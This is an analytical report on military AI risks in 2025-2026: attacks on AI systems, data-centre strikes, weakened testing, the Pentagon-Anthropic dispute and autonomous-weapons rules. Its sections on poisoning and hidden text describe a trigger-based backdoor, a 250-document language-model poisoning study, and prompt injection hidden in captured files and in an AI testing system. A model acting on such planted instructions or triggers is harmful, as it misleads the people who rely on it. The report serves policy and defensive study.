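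Attackers can also tolerate more errors than defenders. After the makers of PHP, a programming language used by many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work and were probably AI-generated, but an attacker who tries 100 exploits needs only one to succeed. Defenders have to be more careful with AI-written fixes, because a single faulty one may shut down a hospital or a radar.

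Defenders have some advantages. They can search their own code for flaws before releasing it, one good fix protects everyone who installs it, and automated attacks leave noticeable traces. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes an exploit that the company believes criminals built with AI to attack a previously unknown flaw. Google found it, possibly in time to prevent a mass attack. Attackers still seem to have gained more from AI than defenders through late 2026, but that could change if defenders learn to test and install fixes as quickly as AI can write them.

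### Altered images, poisoned data and hidden text

An enemy can also attack the AI itself. Kunertova (2026) argues in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* that military AI has no wholly new kinds of weakness compared with other software, but that the consequences of these weaknesses grow as commanders come to depend on it. Drawing on interviews and a workshop, she lists possible attacks that include stealing models, poisoning data, blinding sensors and damaging hardware.

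An adversarial attack on image-recognition software exploits the way the software adds up evidence from thousands of pixels. Changing one pixel slightly hardly affects the result, but tiny changes to 10,000 pixels, each chosen to favour the wrong label, can make the software confidently mislabel a picture that looks normal to a person. The Air Force's target-recognition program, by contrast, failed without enemy interference.

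Such attacks are easier in a laboratory, where a researcher can edit the picture, than in a war, where an army can usually change only the object. A pattern painted on the object has to work from many angles and in bad weather. In 2017, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a toy turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle from almost every angle.

In the closest known wartime example, which is much cruder, Russian crews have laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then at CENTCOM, said in 2024 that tyres make it hard for many vision models to recognise a plane. Nobody has shown publicly that the tyres saved a bomber from attack.

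Poisoning happens earlier, while a model is still learning. An enemy could slip a few hundred pictures of missile launchers into a training set, each with a small yellow square on the launcher's roof and the label "bus". The model may learn that a yellow square means a bus. It would still recognise ordinary launchers, so a test with 10,000 ordinary pictures would not reveal the poisoning. The enemy could then paint yellow squares on its launchers when war began.

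Language models can also learn errors planted in their training data. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic and British researchers, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of several sizes produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. The largest model required no more poisoned documents than the smallest, although it had trained on over 20 times as much text. Gibberish is easy to notice, and the experiment did not show that so few documents could make a model give subtly wrong military advice.

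Hidden text can mislead a language model because the model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of words, and can't always tell which words come from its user. If an enemy expects analysts to summarise a captured file with AI, it could add an instruction, in white letters on a white page, to leave out any mention of a certain port. The file would look ordinary to the analyst, and the summary would read fluently.

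Criminals already use this method. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a Russian-speaking group that planted instructions in an AI company's automated testing system, which then handed over the digital keys to several providers' AI models. The group then tried similar techniques on about 30 AI companies in four days, but failed to reach its target, an unreleased version of Claude. Separately, Microsoft found that a Claude-based coding tool could reveal secrets when it read text from strangers (*Securing CI/CD in an agentic world*, 2026).

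No government has publicly confirmed that poisoned data or hidden text misled a military AI system in combat. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because governments would have reasons to keep it secret and, as Kunertova points out, an attack on a complex system can look just like a malfunction. One false entry in a trusted database was enough to cause the Minab school strike. No enemy had put it there, but a successful attack might look similar from inside a headquarters.

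### Drones against data centres

In the clearest wartime attack on AI infrastructure, Iranian Shahed drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates before dawn on 1 March 2026, the second day of the war with Iran. A third, in Bahrain, was also damaged, though accounts differ on whether Iran meant to hit it. Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that banks, payment systems and delivery apps across the region lost service. An attacker can cause such outages without hitting the computers, because data centres also depend on exposed cooling units and generators.

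The strikes defeated one of the industry's main protections. Amazon divides each region into "availability zones", groups of data centres that should not fail together, but Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that two of the three zones in the Emirates went offline. Zone failures are not independent when an enemy is trying to hit all three. If they were, and each zone had a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given month, at least two would fail in the same month only about once in 3,400 months.

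Maven, the American targeting system, runs on AWS, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, and US forces also used Claude through AWS. There is no public evidence that Iran's strikes on AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE damaged Maven. RUSI thinks Iran very probably did not know whether the sites handled any military work. Amazon declined to comment, and the US military did not disclose whether it had lost anything, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*.

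The number of targets the US struck per day fell by about two-thirds after the first day of its campaign, just as the drones hit. The drop more likely reflects an unusual first-day peak that planners had prepared in advance than a loss of computing. If lost computing had been the cause, the pace would probably have risen again once military work could have moved to other data centres, but it held steady for more than a month, which was long enough for such a move. The US military may have briefly lost some functions, but any such loss did not stop the campaign.

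Cloud computing can also make a military harder to disable. Amazon advised its customers to move their computing to regions outside the war. They could not have done this if they had relied on a single computer room in a headquarters. Ukraine hosts its Delta battlefield system in the public cloud and has kept expanding its digital public services under Russian bombardment. However, moving computing to another region requires working communications, and seventeen undersea cables run through the Red Sea, where the Houthis were again threatening ships.

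This flexibility also makes targeting harder to limit. If military work could be running in any of 20 commercial data centres, an enemy may hit whichever it can reach, cutting off service to the banks and hospitals that share it. Iran's state media threatened more American technology companies on 31 March, including Microsoft, Google and Palantir, and US or Israeli forces reportedly hit a data centre in Tehran, according to NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier*.

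### A rival's AI as the danger

American forces can also be vulnerable to AI they do not own. Before and during the war with Iran, a Chinese company called MizarVision used AI to identify US aircraft, ships and missile defences in satellite pictures. Social media accounts spread the results. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* reports that the results included counts of aircraft by type at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, and the movements of two aircraft carrier groups. MizarVision is not part of China's military but has a certificate that the military's suppliers need.

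The company combined pictures from Chinese and Western sources with the signals that ships and aircraft broadcast. None of this required secret satellites. Analysts have long been able to count parked aircraft in a photograph, but software can do it for every base in a region whenever a new picture arrives.

A satellite picture's usefulness to an enemy depends on its age and on whether the target can move. An air base doesn't move, so a day-old picture still gives good coordinates for its runways and fuel tanks. A carrier sailing at 20 knots could be up to 40 nautical miles from its photographed position after two hours and up to 240 after 12, which makes the area to search 36 times larger. One user of MizarVision's platform told the Inquirer that the company had no real-time access to American satellites, which suggests that its pictures were more dangerous to bases than to ships.

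Attacks on some of the bases followed the company's posts, but nobody has confirmed a causal link, according to the OECD's *Chinese AI Startup Publishes Satellite Intelligence on US Military in Middle East*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents. Iran already knew where the large American bases were, and The Washington Post reported that Russia was giving it targeting information. US officials and other experts disagree about how serious the threat is. Some suspect that Chinese companies exaggerate, and point out that the American operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, surprised China.

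A Chinese satellite can photograph a parked tanker aircraft however good American software is. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth described one response when reporters asked about rivals helping Iran, saying that "ultimately we move things around". Decoys would also help, since MizarVision's software can presumably misidentify objects, as American software does.

### What would make a failure catastrophic

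Most failures so far have been local. A drone misses, or an agent reports a password that doesn't work, and everything else keeps working. The danger is much greater when many units fail for the same reason.

Suppose a force has 1,000 drones, and each has a 5 per cent chance of failing in a battle. If they fail independently, the force will almost always lose between 30 and 70. Suppose instead that all 1,000 run the same recognition model, and the enemy has a 5 per cent chance of having found a pattern that defeats it. The average loss is still 50, but the force loses none in 19 battles out of 20 and all 1,000 in the other. A long series of successful exercises would give commanders little warning of such a loss.

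The force could instead divide the drones among five different models. If the enemy has an independent 5 per cent chance of defeating each one, the chance of losing at least 200 drones rises to about 23 per cent, while the chance of losing all 1,000 falls to one in 3.2 million. A commander who uses several models accepts more frequent partial losses to reduce the risk of losing every drone. In practice, the protection would be weaker, because models trained on similar images often make similar mistakes. Pairing a camera with radar or a heat sensor helps more than adding a second camera-based model, just as NORAD gained from pairing satellites with radars.

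Shared suppliers create the same problem. Storm-0940 compromised ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers, and used that access to reach customers' systems. A flaw in Maven could affect headquarters around the world at once. Sending each update to a tenth of the units first, then waiting before sending it to the rest, would limit the damage from a bad update. The military can also ensure that any language model that reads outside text has no passwords and cannot send orders. Text that tricked the model would then produce only a misleading summary.

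The electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion could in principle disable many kinds of electronics at once over a wide area, and running different software would not protect them. Participants in Kunertova's workshop considered how NATO might respond to a mass attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic. They judged such a pulse highly escalatory and politically unacceptable, and preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare. Shielding every drone would add weight and cost, which defeats the purpose of making drones cheap.

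A fallback limits the damage whatever the cause. Kunertova recommends that NATO maintain and rehearse secondary ways of passing information and use varied systems for early warning. She also warns that people lose skills when they hand tasks to machines. Fallbacks are the practical answer to Schneider's capability/vulnerability paradox, since an enemy gains less from striking a network first if the force can fight without it.

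However, the staff savings that make AI attractive can also remove the fallback if the software fails. If the 18th Airborne Corps can do the work of 2,000 people with 20, losing the software in a war would leave it with 1 per cent of the staff it needed to work at the old pace. Those 20 could still handle the most urgent targets by hand if they had practised doing so. To attack many more, the Army would have to keep paying and training people it does not need when the software is working.

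## Testing, oversight and rules as adoption speeds up, 2025 to 2026

Backups and staged updates limit the damage from undiscovered flaws. Testers are supposed to find such flaws first, but the Pentagon's independent testing office has lost more than half its staff since early 2025. Over the same period, American leaders have set much shorter deadlines for putting new AI into service.

### How delay came to look riskier than error

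Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 describes military AI as a race and sets up seven projects to win it. One is a contest to find new ways of fighting with AI, and another aims to turn intelligence about an enemy into weapons "in hours not years". He gave the project leaders six months to show their first results.

Hegseth also tried to remove causes of delay. The Department of War's strategy creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. The department made the ability to deliver a new model within 30 days of its public release a main criterion for choosing suppliers. Hegseth told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war" and put exercises that make little use of AI under budget review. Officials must track how quickly units receive new systems, how long operations take, how much people use the AI and how much it helps their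 missions. They do not have to track error rates, unless the planned benchmarks for "model objectivity" include them.

The case for faster adoption rests partly on a real problem, which is slow security certification. Officials must certify that software is secure before it can run on a government network, and Kane and Chaudhry say this can take 12 to 18 months. They cite a mid-2026 survey of Pentagon decision-makers, none of whom reported a time under six months. The leading companies release new models every few months, so a unit that waits a year may receive software that is several versions old.

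President Trump gave further reasons on 5 June, when he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He blamed earlier administrations for adopting AI slowly and relying on single suppliers, and wrote that America's competitors were using military AI with little regard for human oversight. He also argued that AI makes operations more precise and so reduces harm to civilians. The memo's four "pillars" are adoption, adaptation of commercial AI, assurance that it works, and accountability. Agencies must give their staff the most advanced models "without delay". The 30-day target comes from Hegseth's strategy, although Kane and Chaudhry attribute a one-month deadline to this memo.

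The memo does give reliability serious attention on paper. It defines robustness, the opposite of brittleness, as maintaining performance even "outside intended operating conditions", and it gave officials until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing AI. Those methods may stay classified, so outsiders may never learn how good they are. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memo doesn't put one office in charge of assurance or direct money to that work.

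Whether delay is the greater risk depends on what the software does. Suppose a new model brings one unit of benefit a day, testing takes 60 days, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the model has a serious flaw that testing would find. Waiting then forgoes 60 units of benefit. If the flaw would do 400 units of damage, testing avoids an expected loss of 20, and the military should field the model at once. If it would do 4,000, testing avoids an expected loss of 200 and is well worth the delay. A model that sorts orders for spare parts probably belongs in the first case and one that proposes targets in the second. War increases both the harm from waiting and the damage that many flaws would do. Hegseth's 30-day target is the same for both kinds of model.

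### A command for autonomous warfare

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command applies similar reasoning to drones. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page schedule dated 30 November. The Pentagon is to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to begin operating by 1 October. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will add its own component.

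Congress must pass a law to create a new command of this kind. The officials in charge plan to discuss its powers with Congress by the end of December, but they wrote that Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't act. Congress seems unlikely to refuse outright, since the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would create a similar command.

The schedule describes the command's mission as building cheap uncrewed systems in large numbers, adapting them and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying targets that cost more than the weapons used against them. These aims fit the evidence from Ukraine better than the older predictions of hyperwar do.

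Hegseth wants the people who fight with drones to work directly with the people who build and buy them. That should shorten the time between a failure in the field and a repair, as it has for Ukrainian drone makers. But people with a stake in a drone's success will then be judging whether it works, which makes independent testers more important.

### What a test has to establish

A test of an artillery shell stays useful for years because the shell doesn't change. One overall score is a poor measure of a language model because the model does many jobs, and the score becomes even less useful once the maker replaces the model, which may happen within months.

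Testers first need results for each task, because a better average can hide a worse result on the task that matters. Suppose a test contains 800 pictures of ships and 200 of missile launchers, and the current model labels 90 per cent of each correctly. Its replacement labels 98 per cent of the ships correctly but only 70 per cent of the launchers. The overall score rises from 90 to 92.4 per cent, but a unit hunting launchers now gets three times as many errors.

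Ruling out rare errors takes a lot of testing. To be 95 per cent confident that a model errs less than once in 100 cases, testers need about 300 cases in a row without a mistake. To show that it errs less than once in 1,000, they need about 3,000. They may not have that many real examples of an unusual weapon.

The test cases also have to include conditions the developers didn't plan for, such as a new camera angle, bad weather, decoys or jamming. Testers should check that a program's confidence falls when its accuracy does, which didn't happen with the Air Force's target-recognition program. For language models, Kane and Chaudhry want tests that try to provoke invented facts and others that hide hostile instructions in documents.

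Testing the software alone is not enough, because its users may behave differently once it improves. Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and wary reviewers catch 80 of the errors. Twenty bad recommendations get through. A better version makes only 50 errors, but the reviewers have come to trust it and catch just 10, so 40 get through. Kane and Chaudhry therefore propose experiments that measure how closely operators check the output when they work at the pace of a real campaign.

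All of this has to happen again when the model changes. Suppose a supplier releases a new version every 90 days, units receive it after 30 days, and a full evaluation takes 60 days from release. Units then use each version for 30 days, a third of its time in service, before anyone knows the results. If the evaluation takes 120 days, the results arrive on the day the next version replaces the one tested.

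Automation could help, because a computer can run thousands of stored cases against a new version overnight. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes benchmarking military AI continuously instead of in occasional trials. Testers would have to keep the cases secret, or developers might tune their models to pass them. The experiments with operators would still need people.

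Kane and Chaudhry also propose a way to save time while keeping these tests. Security reviews check whether software endangers the network it runs on, and capability tests check whether it does its job. They would let new models onto networks with provisional security approval and continuous monitoring, but keep any model out of a targeting cell until independent testers had compared its accuracy with that of human analysts. This would remove much of the delay that Hegseth complains about.

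### Who is left to do the testing

After repeated weapons failures, Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to judge weapons independently of the people who buy them. In May 2025 Hegseth cut it to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support, according to the Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet*. The stated saving was $300 million. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the Washington watchdog POGO, reports that the office then dropped 99 programmes from its oversight list, including the Army's new rifle. The Arms Control Association reported that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

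The Pentagon justified the cuts to its testing office by saying that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the services and combat commands deserved more trust. Greg Zacharias, the office's chief scientist from 2018 to 2021, objected in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* that the cuts affected perhaps 250 testers "who are the cream of the crop". Much of the duplication may have been real, since each service runs its own tests. But Congress set up a separate office because the services also want their programmes to survive.

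The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office has a unit to oversee responsible use of AI. Kane and Chaudhry report that the unit began writing clearer testing procedures in spring 2026, then lost staff to a resignation scheme and an order to return to in-person work. They also found that the Pentagon relies on benchmarks from the companies selling the models.

Meanwhile, the testing workload has grown. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon went from one to eight approved suppliers of leading AI models on its most secret networks. If each supplier releases a new model every three months and the military uses each model for five kinds of work, testers would have to do 160 evaluations a year, or about three a week. The 45 people left in the testing office also have to oversee ships, aircraft and missiles.

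Congress tried to add capacity for testing and oversight in its defence act for fiscal 2026, which authorised a protected environment for trying out AI, a joint evaluation team and a committee to settle who is accountable. Kane and Chaudhry write that, as of August, the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for all three. It had also missed Hegseth's July deadline for the first demonstrations of his seven projects, so the effort to speed up adoption was behind schedule too.

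Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, but he and Kane want the Pentagon to adopt AI faster. They argue that commanders avoid tools they don't trust, and that a credible test of a tool would give them a reason to use it. The Patriot crews of 2003 and some of the officers in Gaza fit this argument poorly, because they trusted their software more than it deserved. Their experience still supports testing, since users who can't judge a tool may trust it too much as easily as too little.

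### The dispute with Anthropic

If the government can't fully check what a model does, a supplier's own limits on its use matter more. In his January strategy, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the two sides could not agree.

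On 27 February 2026 Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then had the company designated a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from working with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The Arms Control Association calls these measures against an American technology company unprecedented.

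The government argues that elected leaders and the chain of command should decide how the military uses its tools, within the law. It also fears losing a tool in the middle of a war. In a June memo, Trump told agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's approval, disable, degrade or materially alter an AI system that troops depend on. That is a reasonable demand to make of any supplier of weapons or ammunition.

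Kane and Chaudhry interpret Anthropic's position as implying that nobody could rely on the government to use the technology appropriately and lawfully. "Any lawful use" also permits a lot, because US policy allows autonomous weapons. Without the contract limits, only the Pentagon's own reviews could keep a language model out of such a weapon. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats the Pentagon's rejection of the limits as a sign that the Pentagon will not keep meaningful safeguards.

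Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, say the central issue is who decides the legal, ethical and safety limits of military AI. Kane and Chaudhry dislike leaving that decision to companies, but think the Pentagon's weak testing undermines its claim to be the only judge. They add that the new policy rewards the suppliers who set the fewest limits, while the Pentagon can't verify what any of them deliver.

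The two sides' main fears can partly be addressed separately. A contract could guarantee uninterrupted service for every agreed use and still exclude fully autonomous weapons. Losing one supplier is also less dangerous when there are eight, which weakens the case for forcing a particular company to accept every lawful use.

The government has instead made its position general policy. Under the June memo, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memo's principles, with waivers of up to a year where national security requires them. Kane and Chaudhry's August account mentions the designation but no settlement.

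### When approval is not control

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission discussed human control of military AI at its hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The commission is a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives that cannot write laws. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university ethics centre, and none represented the Pentagon or an AI company.

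Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told the commission human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. This criticism applies to decision-support systems as much as to autonomous weapons. A rule that requires only an officer's approval doesn't guarantee any of the things she needs to control a strike, which are time to examine the target, evidence that doesn't come from the same software, and the authority to say no.

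A military could measure how well officers catch errors before approving targets. Airport-security managers test screeners by showing them images of fake weapons, and commanders could similarly slip 50 files with known errors into a targeting queue during an exercise. If officers approved 45 of them, their review would be catching very few mistakes, but if they approved only five, it would be a real safeguard, at least at that pace. Repeating the exercise at twice the pace would show how much the safeguard weakens.

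### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012. Its last confirmed revision was in January 2023. Trump's June memo ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, sets a standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" as well as rules for testing and approval. Developers must test weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and test them again after significant changes. People must be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Supervised systems like the Phalanx gun that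 defend ships and bases against sudden attacks don't need this approval.

These rules are demanding for the weapons they cover, but they leave out much of the AI that matters most for machine speed. They exclude cyber operations, where attacks already run fastest. They also set no testing rules for AI that helps choose targets, a gap that NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes. Maven could therefore help officers strike thousands of targets in Iran without going through the directive's weapon reviews.

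A House committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning and target selection. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change". Bondar and Mande's proposal at CSIS would have a similar effect by treating the software behind an attack as a weapon in its own right.

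Just Security points out that some weapons can already act autonomously and are classed as semi-autonomous only because of policy. A commander could change how such a weapon fights without changing its hardware.

Outsiders can't judge how well the reviews work. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through them. U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires the defence secretary to report waivers. Lawmakers therefore learn about exceptions, but not how strictly officials judge the weapons that go through the normal process.

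Senator Gallego (2026), a Democrat from Arizona, asked the Pentagon in June how the revised directive would prevent autonomous weapons and targeting software from hitting American troops. He questioned whether 90 days was enough to analyse the risks. He also warned that an enemy might trick a poorly tested weapon into causing an accident, because an accident could lead an ally to restrict American bases or flights over its territory.

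The Senate committee's draft bill goes further than the directive in several places. It would require weapons to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, and set up a database of failures and near misses. Such records would fill the gap that Airwars found after the 2024 strike in Iraq. The bill would also have the shrunken testing office check these systems, so its effect would depend heavily on funding.

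### Rules between countries

A country's own rules can reduce accidents, but they do little to reassure a rival who can't see them. International meetings have produced less protection than their number suggests.

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement was a political statement, not a treaty. The Senate committee's bill would write the US commitment into law by banning the use of AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate proposal to ban the use of AI in choosing nuclear targets.

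Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for more than a decade. The talks run by consensus, so one country can block a result. In September 2025, 42 countries backed a joint statement in favour of moving to negotiations, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site. The group of experts had until a review conference in November 2026 to finish its work, but there is still no binding treaty.

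The United States has been reluctant to accept a ban. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that some American military leaders think they may have to develop these weapons if competitors do. Allies don't fully agree on wording. The Cove contrasts the American standard with Britain's "appropriate human oversight". Neither standard specifies how much time a person must have or what they must be able to see.

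Separate exchanges in Geneva in June 2026 covered military AI more broadly. In its briefing for them, Human Rights Watch (2026) raised Israel's targeting tools in Gaza. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would probably not cover these tools, because a person approves each strike.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced voluntary principles but have lost support from the largest powers. The United States and China both endorsed the first statement, in The Hague in 2023. The United States endorsed the next, in Seoul in 2024, but China didn't. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China did.

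| | Would it slow a machine-speed exchange? | Could a rival verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Directive 3000.09** | Somewhat, for weapons, but not for cyber operations | No |
| **US-Chinese nuclear statement** | Only at the decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| **A treaty requiring human approval of every attack** | Yes, if it also covered defensive weapons | Barely |
| **REAIM principles** | No | No |

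Both leaders may comply with the nuclear statement even without inspections, because neither gains much from letting software start a nuclear war. But the statement would do nothing to prevent a flash battle between two fleets using conventional weapons.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would govern the fighting itself, but countries would find it harder to trust each other to comply, because any of them could change a drone's software an hour after an inspection. Governments would probably also insist on an exception for missile defence, even though two ships in automatic defensive mode could start a flash war.

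A government whose drone had fired by mistake could show its rival tamper-resistant records, like those in the Senate bill, as evidence that nobody had ordered the attack. But the rival would have to believe that the records were genuine, and the government would have to reveal something about how its weapon chooses targets.

Rules about visible behaviour are easier to check than rules about software. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how their warships and aircraft should behave near each other, and each could see whether the other complied. A modern version might keep armed drones at least 10 nautical miles from the other side's ships. A drone flying at 100 knots would take six minutes to cover that distance, and both crews could watch it on radar. The rule would give much less protection against a missile, which could cover the distance in about a minute.
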